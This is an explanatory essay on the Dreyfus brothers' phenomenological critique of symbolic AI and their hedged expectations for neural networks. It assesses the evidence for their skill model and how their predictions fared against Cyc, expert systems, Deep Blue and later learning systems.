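# The Dreyfus brothers' 1990 assessment of which AI approaches might succeed

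## What was the Dreyfus brothers' 1990 chapter about?

*Towards a reconciliation of phenomenology and AI* is a book chapter by Stuart Dreyfus, a specialist in operations research (the mathematics of planning and decision-making), and his older brother Hubert, a philosopher. It appeared in April 1990 in a collection on the foundations of artificial intelligence. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things are experienced, and the brothers applied it to skill, asking what a good driver or chess player experiences while performing well. Their answer shaped what they expected of computers. In writings between 1988 and 1992, they held that programs built on explicit rules had failed as a route to general intelligence, and that networks that learn from examples might succeed, at least in narrow fields.

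The publisher has made only the chapter's opening public. It deals with Socrates and the idea that understanding a field means having a theory of it. The public can read the brothers' fuller reasoning from those years in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 *Daedalus* essay that repeats part of that opening almost word for word, and in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article in *AI & Society*.

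### The authors and the book

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) spent most of his career at Berkeley. His colleague Hans Sluga, in the University of California's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*, traces his thinking to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, from whom Dreyfus took the idea that practical engagement with the world ("knowing how") comes before conceptual understanding ("knowing that"). In the mid-1960s Dreyfus taught at MIT, then a centre of AI research, and became involved in the argument over whether machines could think. According to Brey (2001), his early report on the field was the first detailed critique of AI published. His book *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972.

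Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician in Berkeley's department of industrial engineering and operations research, had built formal models of decision-making himself. The publication list in MaRDI's *Stuart E. Dreyfus* shows that by 1959 he was writing about dynamic programming, a technique that solves a long chain of decisions by working out the best choice at each step. Much of his later research concerned how far mathematics and computers could aid or replace human decision-makers.

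Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks edited the collection, *The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1990). It grew out of a 1986 workshop in Las Cruces, New Mexico, supported by the US National Science Foundation. The editors added older classics and newly commissioned pieces to the workshop's papers and discussions. In the *Preface*, Partridge (1990) mentions an "unreformed core" of AI practitioners who thought that help from philosophers, psychologists or linguists could only get in the way. The editors gave connectionism, as research on neural networks was then known, its own part of the book. They put the Dreyfus chapter elsewhere, under "Limitations on Current AI Technology".

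### Three kinds of system

Symbolic AI represents the world in explicit symbols and reasons over them by rules. By 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the RAND Corporation, had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything, including features of the real world, and that a program could supply the rules relating them. They later proposed that manipulating symbols in this way is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The brothers called the resulting programs conventional AI. For example, a chess program might use the values 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 5 for a rook, with the rule "exchange whenever you capture more than you lose". It would always give up a knight for a rook, and anyone could see why by reading the values and the rule.

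An expert system is a symbolic program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Its builders, called "knowledge engineers", questioned specialists and turned their answers into facts and rules of thumb for a computer. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus from about 1997, describes two of the best known. DENDRAL worked out a compound's molecular structure from mass spectrograph readings. MYCIN made a diagnosis from blood test results and estimated how reliable it was.

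A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. No one programs it with rules for the task. A trainer supplies example inputs with the correct outputs, and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths until the network produces those outputs. Suppose a unit has two incoming connections, each of strength 0.3, and switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5. The trainer wants it on when only the first input is active. The total is 0.3, so the unit stays off, and the procedure raises the first connection's strength by 0.1 and tries again. After three corrections, that connection's strength is 0.6 and the unit switches on. The second connection stays at 0.3 because its input was inactive. Larger networks have layers of units between input and output, and a procedure called back propagation works backwards from the output to calculate how changing each connection's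 strength would alter the error.

### Socrates and the expert who gave examples

The brothers open the chapter with what they call the traditional account of skills. They write that philosophers from Socrates through Plato, Leibniz and Kant assumed that understanding a field means having a theory of it, and that conventional AI and knowledge engineering inherited this assumption. A theory, in their sense, uses abstract principles such as laws, rules or programs to relate objective features, which stay the same in every context. The exchange rule in chess is a simple theory of this kind, since a rook counts 5 wherever it stands. Later philosophers in the tradition extended the assumption to everyday practice, which they thought rested on a theory the practitioner holds unconsciously. In the 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus credit that step to Leibniz, who thought the unwritten skills of the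 trades were "just another theory more complex and particular".

The chapter contrasts this with a scene from one of Plato's early dialogues. Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet and so an expert on pious behaviour, what is characteristic of piety, because he wants a standard for judging anyone's actions. Euthyphro answers with examples of men and gods doing things that everyone considers pious. Socrates keeps pressing for the rules. Euthyphro insists that he can tell pious acts from impious ones, but he cannot state any rule for doing so. Craftsmen, poets and statesmen could not give Socrates rules for their expertise either.

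In their later essay on Socrates and expert systems, Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss why experts give examples when asked for the rules they follow. Plato's answer, at least for fields like morality and mathematics, was that experts once learned the principles and have forgotten them. The brothers find the same answer in Edward Feigenbaum, a leading promoter of expert systems, who compared expertise to tying one's shoes. A child thinks hard about each step, but an adult's knowledge has become "compiled" and runs without attention. On this view, experts still use the rules, and a patient interviewer can get them out. The brothers concluded instead that experts have no such rules and give examples because their expertise consists of examples. Feigenbaum himself reported that specialists would agree with a proposed rule, then add that it turned out not to be true once you had seen enough patients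 or chip designs.

The Euthyphro story fits both readings, because a person who cannot state a rule may not have one, or may have one but be unable to access it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus acknowledge this in their 1992 article, where they find the hidden-theory picture of experts exceedingly implausible, "although it is not provably mistaken". To make their own reading more likely, they needed to explain what happens as someone acquires a skill.

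### The five-stage skill model

By 1990, the Dreyfus brothers had been working on a model of skill acquisition for a decade. The first version, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), was a report for the US Air Force. Its stages were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. In their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine*, the brothers dropped mastery and added "advanced beginner" after novice. In their model, learners move from abstract principles to concrete cases, the reverse of the common opinion, which they associated with the psychologist Jean Piaget. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarizes the model, with chess as one of two running examples.

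The novice learns features that a person can recognize without any skill, and rules for acting on them. In chess, these are the fixed values of the pieces, a rule to exchange pieces whenever doing so gains points, and a rule defining the centre squares, which the player should try to control when no profitable exchange is available. The novice follows these rules as a computer follows a program, and plays poorly. A player who always exchanges for points will eventually fall for a sacrifice, in which the opponent gives up material to gain a better position.

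An advanced beginner at chess has seen enough real positions to recognize features that nobody can define precisely, such as a weakened king's side, an overextended position, or a strong pawn structure. Teachers teach these with good examples. The player can now follow maxims like "attack a weakened king's side". Unlike a rule, a maxim is useless to someone who does not already understand the game a little.

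With more experience, a chess player notices too much and has no rules for deciding what matters. At the competent stage, he copes by choosing a plan and ignoring whatever doesn't bear on it. A Class A player (a strong amateur) who decides to attack the king will disregard weaknesses in his own position and the loss of pieces that play no part in the attack. Because he has no list of rules for when such a plan is right, he feels responsible for the choice. He is euphoric when it works and has a feeling in the pit of his stomach when it doesn't. Stuart Dreyfus argues that these emotions help the player improve, because joy and remorse strengthen the ways of seeing that worked and weaken the others. In his view, learners who retreat to rules get no further than competence. He cites the nursing researcher Patricia Benner, who found that student nurses who stayed detached stopped developing and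 eventually burned out.

A proficient chess player, at master level, no longer deliberately chooses a plan. He looks at the board and sees that it is time to attack, but he still has to calculate how. There are far more ways to react to a situation than ways to see what is going on in it, so the ability to see how to respond takes longer to develop.

The expert, a grandmaster, also sees which move to make. Over years of play, the expert has come to distinguish smaller groups among positions that look alike to the proficient player, each with its own response. Dreyfus repeats an estimate that an expert chess player can tell apart roughly 100,000 types of position. In the 1992 article, the brothers see no reason to think that expert play uses the beginner's rules or any others. An expert who goes back to the old rules plays haltingly. If they are right, a knowledge engineer who asks a grandmaster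 for rules will get the ones the grandmaster learned as a child.

### How good is the evidence?

The model has long been used outside the debate on AI, though there is less evidence for it than that use suggests. In the review *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training* (2025), it is still the most cited theoretical framework for teaching procedures.

Most of the chapter is description. For the 1980 report, the brothers organized what performers had said about learning. They drew on a detailed account by David Sudnow, trained as an ethnographer, of teaching himself to improvise jazz, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies of how chess players see the board, and interviews with pilots. They defended this choice by arguing that laboratories distort skill. In an experiment on setting bail, judges followed the published guidelines, but the same judges relied heavily on the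 recommendations of attorneys and probation officers when researchers watched them in court. The brothers also cited an experiment in which 24 people tested a conditional rule. Twenty-two answered correctly when the rule concerned stamps on sealed envelopes, but seven did when it concerned arbitrary symbols. This result is good evidence that familiar material helps people reason, but it doesn't show much about whether experts reason by rules.

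In the brothers' own experiment, the international master Julio Kaplan played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. He "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, reply that the brothers published too little to judge the result, leaving unclear how much weaker the opponent was and whether the odd setting also put him off. Larger controlled experiments have found that players choose markedly worse moves when a competing task occupies their working memory. Gobet and Chassy add that clear evidence for separate stages is scarce, and that a person can be expert in one part of a field and clumsy in another. In physics, learning even seems to run the other way, since novices attend to the surface of a problem and experts to its abstract structure. The philosophical paper *Motor skill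 depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) objects that the brothers turn expert action into a kind of sharp perception and leave out what the performer knows.

The longest dispute is over whether experts calculate. Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 2004 that an expert normally "does not even think". When the psychologist Fernand Gobet took the brothers to mean that experts never search ahead, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature, because the claim covered only times "when things are proceeding normally" and *Mind Over Machine* has a whole section on how experts deliberate. Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, went back to de Groot's records of players thinking aloud and found search in every one, including those for a position ordinary enough to remind several players of games they knew. On chess, Gobet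 has the stronger case. Strong players do see good moves at once and still play fairly well at high speed, but they play worse than when they have more time, so calculation must contribute something.

Herbert Simon, whose symbolic programs Hubert Dreyfus had attacked for years, agreed with the brothers that expert intuition was fast, perceptual and the product of long practice. He explained a chess player's intuition by "chunks", small patterns of pieces that the player has learned to associate with a move. A symbolic program can store each association as a rule of the form "if this pattern, then that action". The brothers answered that a position contains many chunks, each associated with its own move, and that Simon had not explained how the player chooses among them. They thought the player responds to the position as a whole.

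Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested this difference. They showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, asked which side was better and by how much, and compared the answers with a chess program's evaluations. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in error, which supports the idea that experts grasp a whole position quickly. But players judged crowded positions, with about 25 pieces, less accurately than positions with about 16. Chassy and colleagues argue that this counts against the brothers, because someone who never breaks a position into parts should not be hindered by having more of them. Two of the four researchers had proposed the rival theory, and the prediction is the researchers' own inference from the Dreyfus model. A defender of the model could reply that crowded positions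 vary more, so even a grandmaster has seen fewer similar ones.

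## Which AI approaches did the brothers think could not work, and were they right?

The skill model gave the brothers a reason to expect trouble for any program that works from rules. In the 1988 essay, they argued against symbolic AI in general and against two ways of giving it everyday knowledge, microworlds and frames. In the 1992 article, they argued against expert systems and against programs that store past cases. They have mostly been right about everyday knowledge, but symbolic methods have done much better in chess and mathematics, where people can state the rules completely.

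### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis was that being a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including people, would turn out on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organized to show general intelligence.

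In a note to the 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain that simulating a neural network on a digital computer does not confirm the hypothesis, even though the computer is manipulating zeros and ones. The symbols in symbolic AI stand for things in the world, such as a pawn or a fever, but a computer's zeros and ones need not stand for anything. The brothers thought that confusing the two had given people unearned confidence in symbolic AI.

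Their case against the hypothesis was largely historical. From 1955 to 1965, researchers concentrated on representation and search. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver compared descriptions of the current situation and the goal, then applied any available operation that reduced the difference. Methods like this worked on puzzles and on proofs in logic, where the statement of the problem contains nearly everything the solver needs to know. Everyday problems usually require knowledge that isn't in the problem statement, and researchers spent the next two decades trying to supply it.

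### Microworlds and frames

Between 1965 and 1975, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert led work at MIT on small, isolated domains called microworlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for example, carried out commands in a subset of English about a simplified world of blocks. Researchers hoped to make such domains more realistic and combine them until programs approached real-world understanding.

The brothers objected that human domains can't be modelled separately and then combined, as physicists do with simple systems. Business and theatre both presuppose an everyday understanding. To follow a business deal, someone must already know what a promise is and why people want money. A business microworld without this understanding lacks what makes the deal intelligible, and adding a theatre microworld with the same gap will not supply it. Winograd came to share these doubts, "lost faith" in AI, and by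 1988 was teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

In 1973 Minsky proposed frames as a way to represent everyday background directly. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold what is always true of the situation, and its lower levels have slots for the details. The slots usually have default values, so a birthday frame might include a cake until the program learns that there isn't one. Roger Schank's scripts did something similar for familiar sequences of events, such as a meal in a restaurant.

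The brothers saw this as an old idea with a discouraging history. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had described the mind's representation of an object as a rule listing which features are certain and which are only expected. He spent twenty-five years trying to spell out such representations for everyday objects and kept having to include more of what people understand about the world. At seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task".

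Heidegger, whose mentor was Husserl, thought the task was misconceived. Someone using a hammer exercises a skill in a setting of other tools, purposes and social roles, and doesn't need to represent that setting as a list of facts. A programmer could put facts about hammering in a frame, but the program would still need a way to identify which ones mattered in a given situation. Winograd saw the same difficulty. He thought the hard part was formalizing the background that determines which scripts and goals are relevant and how they interact.

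### No theory, or no theory yet?

By the mid-1970s, AI researchers had to face what became known as the commonsense knowledge problem, the difficulty of stating in facts and rules what people understand about everyday situations. The brothers concluded that nobody had managed to write this understanding down and, more strongly, that everyday life has no theory to write down. In the 1988 essay they say that symbolic AI seems to be failing because it is "simply false" that every domain must have a theory. Elsewhere in the essay they suggest more cautiously that commonsense physics may have no theoretical structure. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may simply learn typical cases and how to respond to them.

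The evidence available in 1990 supported the weak conclusion but could not establish the strong one, because fifteen years of failure would also be unsurprising if the theory existed but was very large. Minsky had once hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, and the most ambitious attempt to collect them had begun only in 1984.

Besides citing the record of failure, the brothers argued that anyone who tries to write out commonsense physics either needs more common sense to understand the facts and rules, or produces formulas too complex to be in a child's mind. For example, the rule that water runs out of a tipped glass fails if the water is frozen or the glass has a lid, and a list of exceptions will have exceptions of its own. This is a serious difficulty for a programmer, but it doesn't prove that the list never ends. The point about children is a weaker objection to AI,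 because a computer could use formulas that no child has in mind.

The essay also exaggerates how quickly confidence collapsed. According to the essay, Minsky predicted that AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, then five years later called it one of the hardest problems in science. But Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates the prediction to 1967, fifteen years before the second remark.

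### Cyc

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the nearest thing to a test of whether people can write down common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, described it as something like an expert system for all everyday objects and actions. By then his team had spent a person-century writing about a million general statements by hand, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

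Lenat thought a program had to know such things before it could learn by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. Lenat wrote that statistics would not resolve such questions. He expected that with a million hand-written statements, the system could start gathering more knowledge from text in the mid-1990s.

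Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate Cyc's reasoning with an example. A user describes a person watching their daughter take her first step, and asks whether the person is smiling. Cyc's rules include these: people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. The result is an argument that the person is smiling, but not a proof, because every rule has exceptions. Lenat's team dealt with exceptions by assigning statements to contexts. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except in the context of heart surgery. The brothers' objection to frames applies here too, because the program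 still needs a way to tell which context a new situation belongs to.

By 2023 the team had put 2,000 person-years into Cyc and entered tens of millions of statements. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and judges the project a failure because the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Lenat and Marcus, however, reported that Cyc could answer any of trillions of commonsense questions almost instantly on a laptop and show every step of its reasoning. Outsiders have had little opportunity to check this claim. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research, possibly because it was a closed system.

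Cyc strongly supports the brothers' weak conclusion. It also makes the strong one more plausible, since forty years of work produced an ever longer list and no sign of a compact theory behind it. But a theory of everyday life might still exist and take too much work to write by hand.

Meanwhile, other researchers had solved puzzles like Lenat's without writing down any commonsense knowledge. His sentence about the police is a variant of one in Winograd's 1972 thesis, and the computer scientist Hector Levesque later built a test from such sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that no program did much better than chance in 2016, but by 2019 neural networks trained on large amounts of text scored above 90%. They deny that a high score on this test demonstrates commonsense reasoning. But the scores do show that Lenat was wrong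 about what such sentences require, and they fit the brothers' suggestion that competence can come from a great many cases.

### Expert systems

Expert systems avoided most of the commonsense problem by keeping to narrow fields. The brothers thought these systems would still fall short, because specialists do not have the rules that knowledge engineers were trying to get out of them. In their 1992 article, the brothers support this with three observations. Experts respond extremely quickly and easily. Even the most complicated expert systems had failed to reach true expert level in fields where people can check the quality of the results. And neural networks could already behave somewhat intelligently, though well below expert level, without anything an observer could interpret as a theory of the field.

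The speed of experts is weak evidence that they don't follow rules, because people might also apply well-practised rules quickly. Neural networks showed that a system can manage without a theory, but people might still use one. The poor performance of expert systems is stronger evidence, since their builders had set out to match specialists.

Many of these systems were nevertheless useful. Muehlhauser quotes examples from a textbook history of the boom. A program called R1 configured customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development, with estimated savings of $10 million a year. Configuring a computer suits a rule-based program unusually well, because engineers designed the parts and can state which ones fit together.

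The enthusiasm did not last. In 1995 Lenat described the rest of the world as disillusioned and pessimistic about symbolic AI, and in 2023 he and Marcus wrote that almost all AI researchers had moved away from it. The brothers were right that interviewing specialists was not a general way to build programs that performed as well as the specialists. They wrote less about how much money a company could save with a program that performed worse than an expert.

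### Stored cases

Simon himself had given up the idea that experts solve problems step by step. He proposed that they remember tens of thousands of situations and the responses that succeeded. A program could imitate this by storing cases separately, finding those most similar to the current situation, and reusing or combining their responses.

The brothers asked how the program would measure similarity. Suppose a doctor's new patient is 70 years old with a temperature of 39°C. One stored patient was 68, had a temperature of 37°C, and went home. Another was 30, had a temperature of 39°C, and needed a hospital bed. If one degree counts as much as one year, the new patient is 4 units from the first and 40 from the second, so the program sends the new patient home. If one degree counts as much as 25 years, the distances are 52 and 40, so the program recommends the hospital. The stored cases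 do not determine which weighting is right. The brothers also asked how to combine similar cases that call for contradictory responses. Experts are not aware of using any such procedure, so a programmer would have to guess the answers or "plumb the expert's unconscious".

Current systems offer a third option, learning the measure from data. A neural network turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts the network so that related texts get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. With lists of two numbers, (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 against (0.8, 0.2) but only 0.18 against (0.1, 0.9). In document retrieval, a program finds the stored passages that score highest against a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. When passages conflict, the model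 also has to reconcile them, and it can do this badly.

This largely answers the practical objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes a more Heideggerian complaint, that these systems reduce context to calculable closeness and compute what is relevant without caring about anything. That may be so, but a program can find the right document without caring about it. A more practical worry is that a passage can be close in topic but wrong for the purpose. The brothers' objection to stored cases as an account of *human* expertise is unaffected, because the success of retrieval software is not evidence that experts retrieve cases. Neural networks, the approach the brothers preferred, were also needed to make the similarity measure work.

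### Chess and mathematics

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second on average and scored them using features, many of them from chess books, that its designers had built into its chips. This is a theory of the domain in the brothers' sense, with explicit features and rules relating them. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess at the highest human level with such a theory if it searches enough positions, though the brothers may still have been right that grandmasters don't play this way.

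There had been earlier signs of this, such as when Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988. Many AI researchers were also surprised in 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), McDermott admits he told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?* (2005), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Hubert Dreyfus were still arguing about what the match meant.

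Deep Blue's win is weak evidence about AI in everyday life, because in chess the board and a short record of earlier moves contain everything relevant, and a program can test a move by looking ahead. The brothers accepted that some fields have this kind of formal structure. They wrote that abstract laws can describe the subject matter of theoretical physics, even though *doing* physics takes background skills that may resist formalization.

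Mathematics in 2026 shows a similar division. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and computer checks by an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, also confirmed it. The checking is entirely symbolic, while Claude is a neural network that learned from examples.

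In 1988 the brothers had called it premature to think about combining the two approaches. They argued that neither had accomplished enough, and that a system could not simply switch between them, because even in logic people rely on a sense of what is relevant. Proof checking largely avoids that difficulty, because the mathematician and the network decide what is worth trying and the checker only has to determine whether each step follows. Lenat and Marcus had suggested a looser combination for everyday reasoning, in which a language model and a logic-based system would check each other's conclusions.

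### How others scored the early predictions

Hubert Dreyfus had been making forecasts about symbolic AI since his 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and AI*. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call several of them "astoundingly prescient", especially for someone with no background in the field. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he identified ambiguous language, context and the unconscious side of recognizing objects as serious obstacles. They think his main mistake was pushing his predictions to extremes. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that in the long run researchers should think about "non-digital automata". By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

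Muehlhauser also found the 1965 critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He thought some of it seemed extreme only because of loose wording, since Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the symbolic methods of the time. That is a fair defence of many passages, but the advice about non-digital machines was still wrong, because today's neural networks run on digital computers.

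*Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of the computing journal *Informatica* subtitled "Were Dreyfus and Winograd right?", was more enthusiastic. Its three guest editors answered yes in their introduction. They also reprinted the brothers' 1988 essay and described it, with a paper by Winograd, as the motto of the issue, so their verdict was hardly independent. It does show that some computer scientists had come to agree with the brothers by the mid-1990s.

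Papert, a main target of Dreyfus's criticism, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that people praised the early papers because they liked the conclusions and didn't care about the quality of the arguments. Armstrong and colleagues later partly answered this complaint by crediting Dreyfus for his reasons as well as his conclusions, citing his understanding of why computers would struggle with ambiguity.

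## Why did they think neural networks might succeed, and what did they expect to go wrong?

The Dreyfus brothers' main objection to symbolic AI did not apply to neural networks, because a designer can build one without a theory of the domain. But they worried about generalization, doubting that a trained network would respond to cases outside its training examples as a person would. By 1992 they had an idea of how to make humanlike responses more likely.

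### What the designer supplies

In their 1992 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus list what the designer of a neural network still has to decide: the features used to describe a situation, how to encode them as activity in the input units, how to encode the answers, the training examples and the learning rule. In chess, the designer might encode which piece stands on each square, but does not write rules for choosing a move. This suited the brothers' account of skill, in which experts respond without rules because thousands of past situations have changed their brains. They wrote that their model had "cried out for connectionist implementation".

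In the 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus deny that a trained network's connection strengths contain a theory of its domain. They accept that an observer can describe the network's units as feature detectors. Each unit just above the inputs switches on for a certain set of input patterns, so the observer can invent a name for that set and call the unit a detector of that feature. Units in the next layer then detect combinations of those features, and so on. But if a trainer teaches the network one more example that it used to get wrong, some units will start responding to different sets of patterns. They argue that the features were therefore never a fixed part of the domain's structure.

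They also discussed a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. Some of its units corresponded roughly to features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most did not. For some random starting strengths of its connections, the network seemed to learn the relationships without using those features in any obvious way.

The argument about changing features is not conclusive, since scientists also revise their theories when new data come in. But the practical case for networks doesn't depend on it, because even if a trained network contains a theory, its designer didn't have to know the theory in advance.

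### The perceptron dispute

The brothers thought AI researchers had abandoned neural networks too early. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns into classes. He reasoned that intelligent behaviour would be hard to specify formally, and that it would be easier to specify a physical system and find out what it could learn to do.

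Minsky and Papert, who were competing with the perceptron projects for funding, began circulating drafts of a book criticizing the approach around 1965 and published it as *Perceptrons* in 1969. They proved that a single-layer perceptron needs an absurdly large number of components to do certain simple things, such as telling whether an odd number of points in an image are switched on.

A case with two points shows the difficulty. Suppose a single unit receives inputs from the points through connections of strength *a* and *b*, and switches on when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It should be on when exactly one point is on, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*, but *a* + *b* must not be. The unit must also stay off when both points are off, so *t* can't be negative. No numbers meet these conditions, because if *t* is zero or positive, two numbers greater than *t* add up to more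 than *t*. Adding a layer solves the problem. One intermediate unit switches on when at least one point is on, another switches on when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first.

Minsky and Papert's proofs about perceptrons did not cover networks with more layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to such networks would be sterile, yet most AI researchers took the matter as settled. The Dreyfus brothers attributed this to a philosophical prejudice against holism, here the idea that a network can respond to a whole pattern without picking out fixed features of it. They also thought researchers had assumed that thinking was separate from pattern recognition and more important than it. A program that proved theorems therefore looked more impressive than a perceptron that struggled to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

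The decline of perceptrons also had practical causes, some of which the brothers mention. Perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation to solve easy problems, and the computers of the time were slow. It was also unclear how to train several layers. The brothers credit Rosenblatt with proving that one such training procedure would work. Laveen Kanal, who built layered networks at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, was less impressed by Rosenblatt's work on this problem. In a 1991 foreword quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he calls a paper by Rosenblatt and two colleagues "murky indeed" and says it did not demonstrate a procedure that reliably settled on an answer. Prejudice may have contributed to the decline, but the brothers give too little weight to the lack of a training method that other researchers trusted.

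Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s, as symbolic AI stalled on the commonsense knowledge problem. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on networks edited by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, sold six thousand copies on its first day of sale in 1986. The brothers thought the failure of symbolic AI had vindicated Rosenblatt's intuition that the everyday world would be too hard to formalize, but they did not conclude that networks would succeed.

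### How confident were they?

In 1988 the brothers wrote that neural network research "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had. Neural networks did not depend on every domain having a theory, but the brothers thought it might be "just too hard" to build a network sufficiently like the human brain.

They were more specific in 1992, writing that network research might produce expertise in isolated domains, though this was "by no means" certain. They saw no obvious theoretical reason why it should fail in a field like chess, where human biological needs and social behaviour matter little, but they called the practical problems immense. They also said that their account gave no reason for optimism about achieving general artificial intelligence in the twenty-first century. Even their limited hope for isolated domains depended on researchers changing how they trained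 networks.

### What counts as the same type of case?

A network generalizes if, after enough examples of one type, it gives the right output for further cases of that type. The brothers asked what makes two cases the same type. They compared the problem to the number sequences in intelligence tests, which always have more than one possible continuation. After 2, 4, 8, most people would say 16, because each number is double the last. But 14 also fits, if the gaps between the numbers are 2, 4 and 6. Someone who answers 14 has also generalized, using a different rule. Similarly, a network that gives a strange answer may have been following a definition of the type that differs from the designer's but agrees with it on every training example.

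In the 1992 article, the brothers illustrate this with what they call a legend. The US Army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same woods without tanks. The network also did well on photographs it had not seen, but failed completely on a new set taken later. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, which meant the network had learned to detect shadows.

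This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ in the decade, the kind of tank, the weather and how the mistake was discovered. One person remembered hearing it told about pigeons in 1984. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. Kanal did work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but he recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the results. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk at about that time on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The legend most likely began when people repeated his suggestion as a finding. Hubert Dreyfus helped to spread it by telling the story in his 1992 book *What Computers Still Can't Do* without calling it a legend.

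The mistake itself is possible. The same investigation mentions a real image classifier, though not a neural network, that recognized horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. But the brothers concluded too much from the story when they wrote that a network "must share size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization with the human brain" to share people's sense of what matters. The Army could have dealt with the shadows much more simply, by photographing the woods with and without tanks in both kinds of weather.

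### Many networks fit the same examples

Better examples remove particular mistakes, but the brothers thought a network has too many adjustable connections for even tens of thousands of examples to determine the strength of every one. Two networks that agree on every training case can therefore respond quite differently to new ones if they started from different strengths or used different learning procedures.

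Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every situation in a domain, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible situations. A trainer labels 1,000 of them "act" or "don't act", which leaves 24. Each of the 24 could have either label, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, ways to complete the list, and all of them fit the training data. Any one of the 24 situations is labeled "act" in exactly half of these completions. Without some further assumption, the 1,000 examples provide no guidance about the rest.

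Every learning system has further assumptions built in. Suppose the designer builds a network that can only learn rules based on a single feature, such as "act whenever feature 3 is present". There are 20 such rules, two for each feature. Any two of them disagree on at least 512 of the 1,024 situations, so at most one can fit the 1,000 labelled examples. If one does, it also determines the network's response to the other 24 situations.

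In 1988 the brothers agreed that this solution, restricting what a network can learn, makes the network generalize as the designer wants, but they objected that the intelligence then comes from the designer. If the right action depends on features 3 and 7 together, the network in the example will never find the rule. That might not matter in a toy problem, but in everyday life people have to generalize in different ways in different contexts, and the designer can't anticipate them all.

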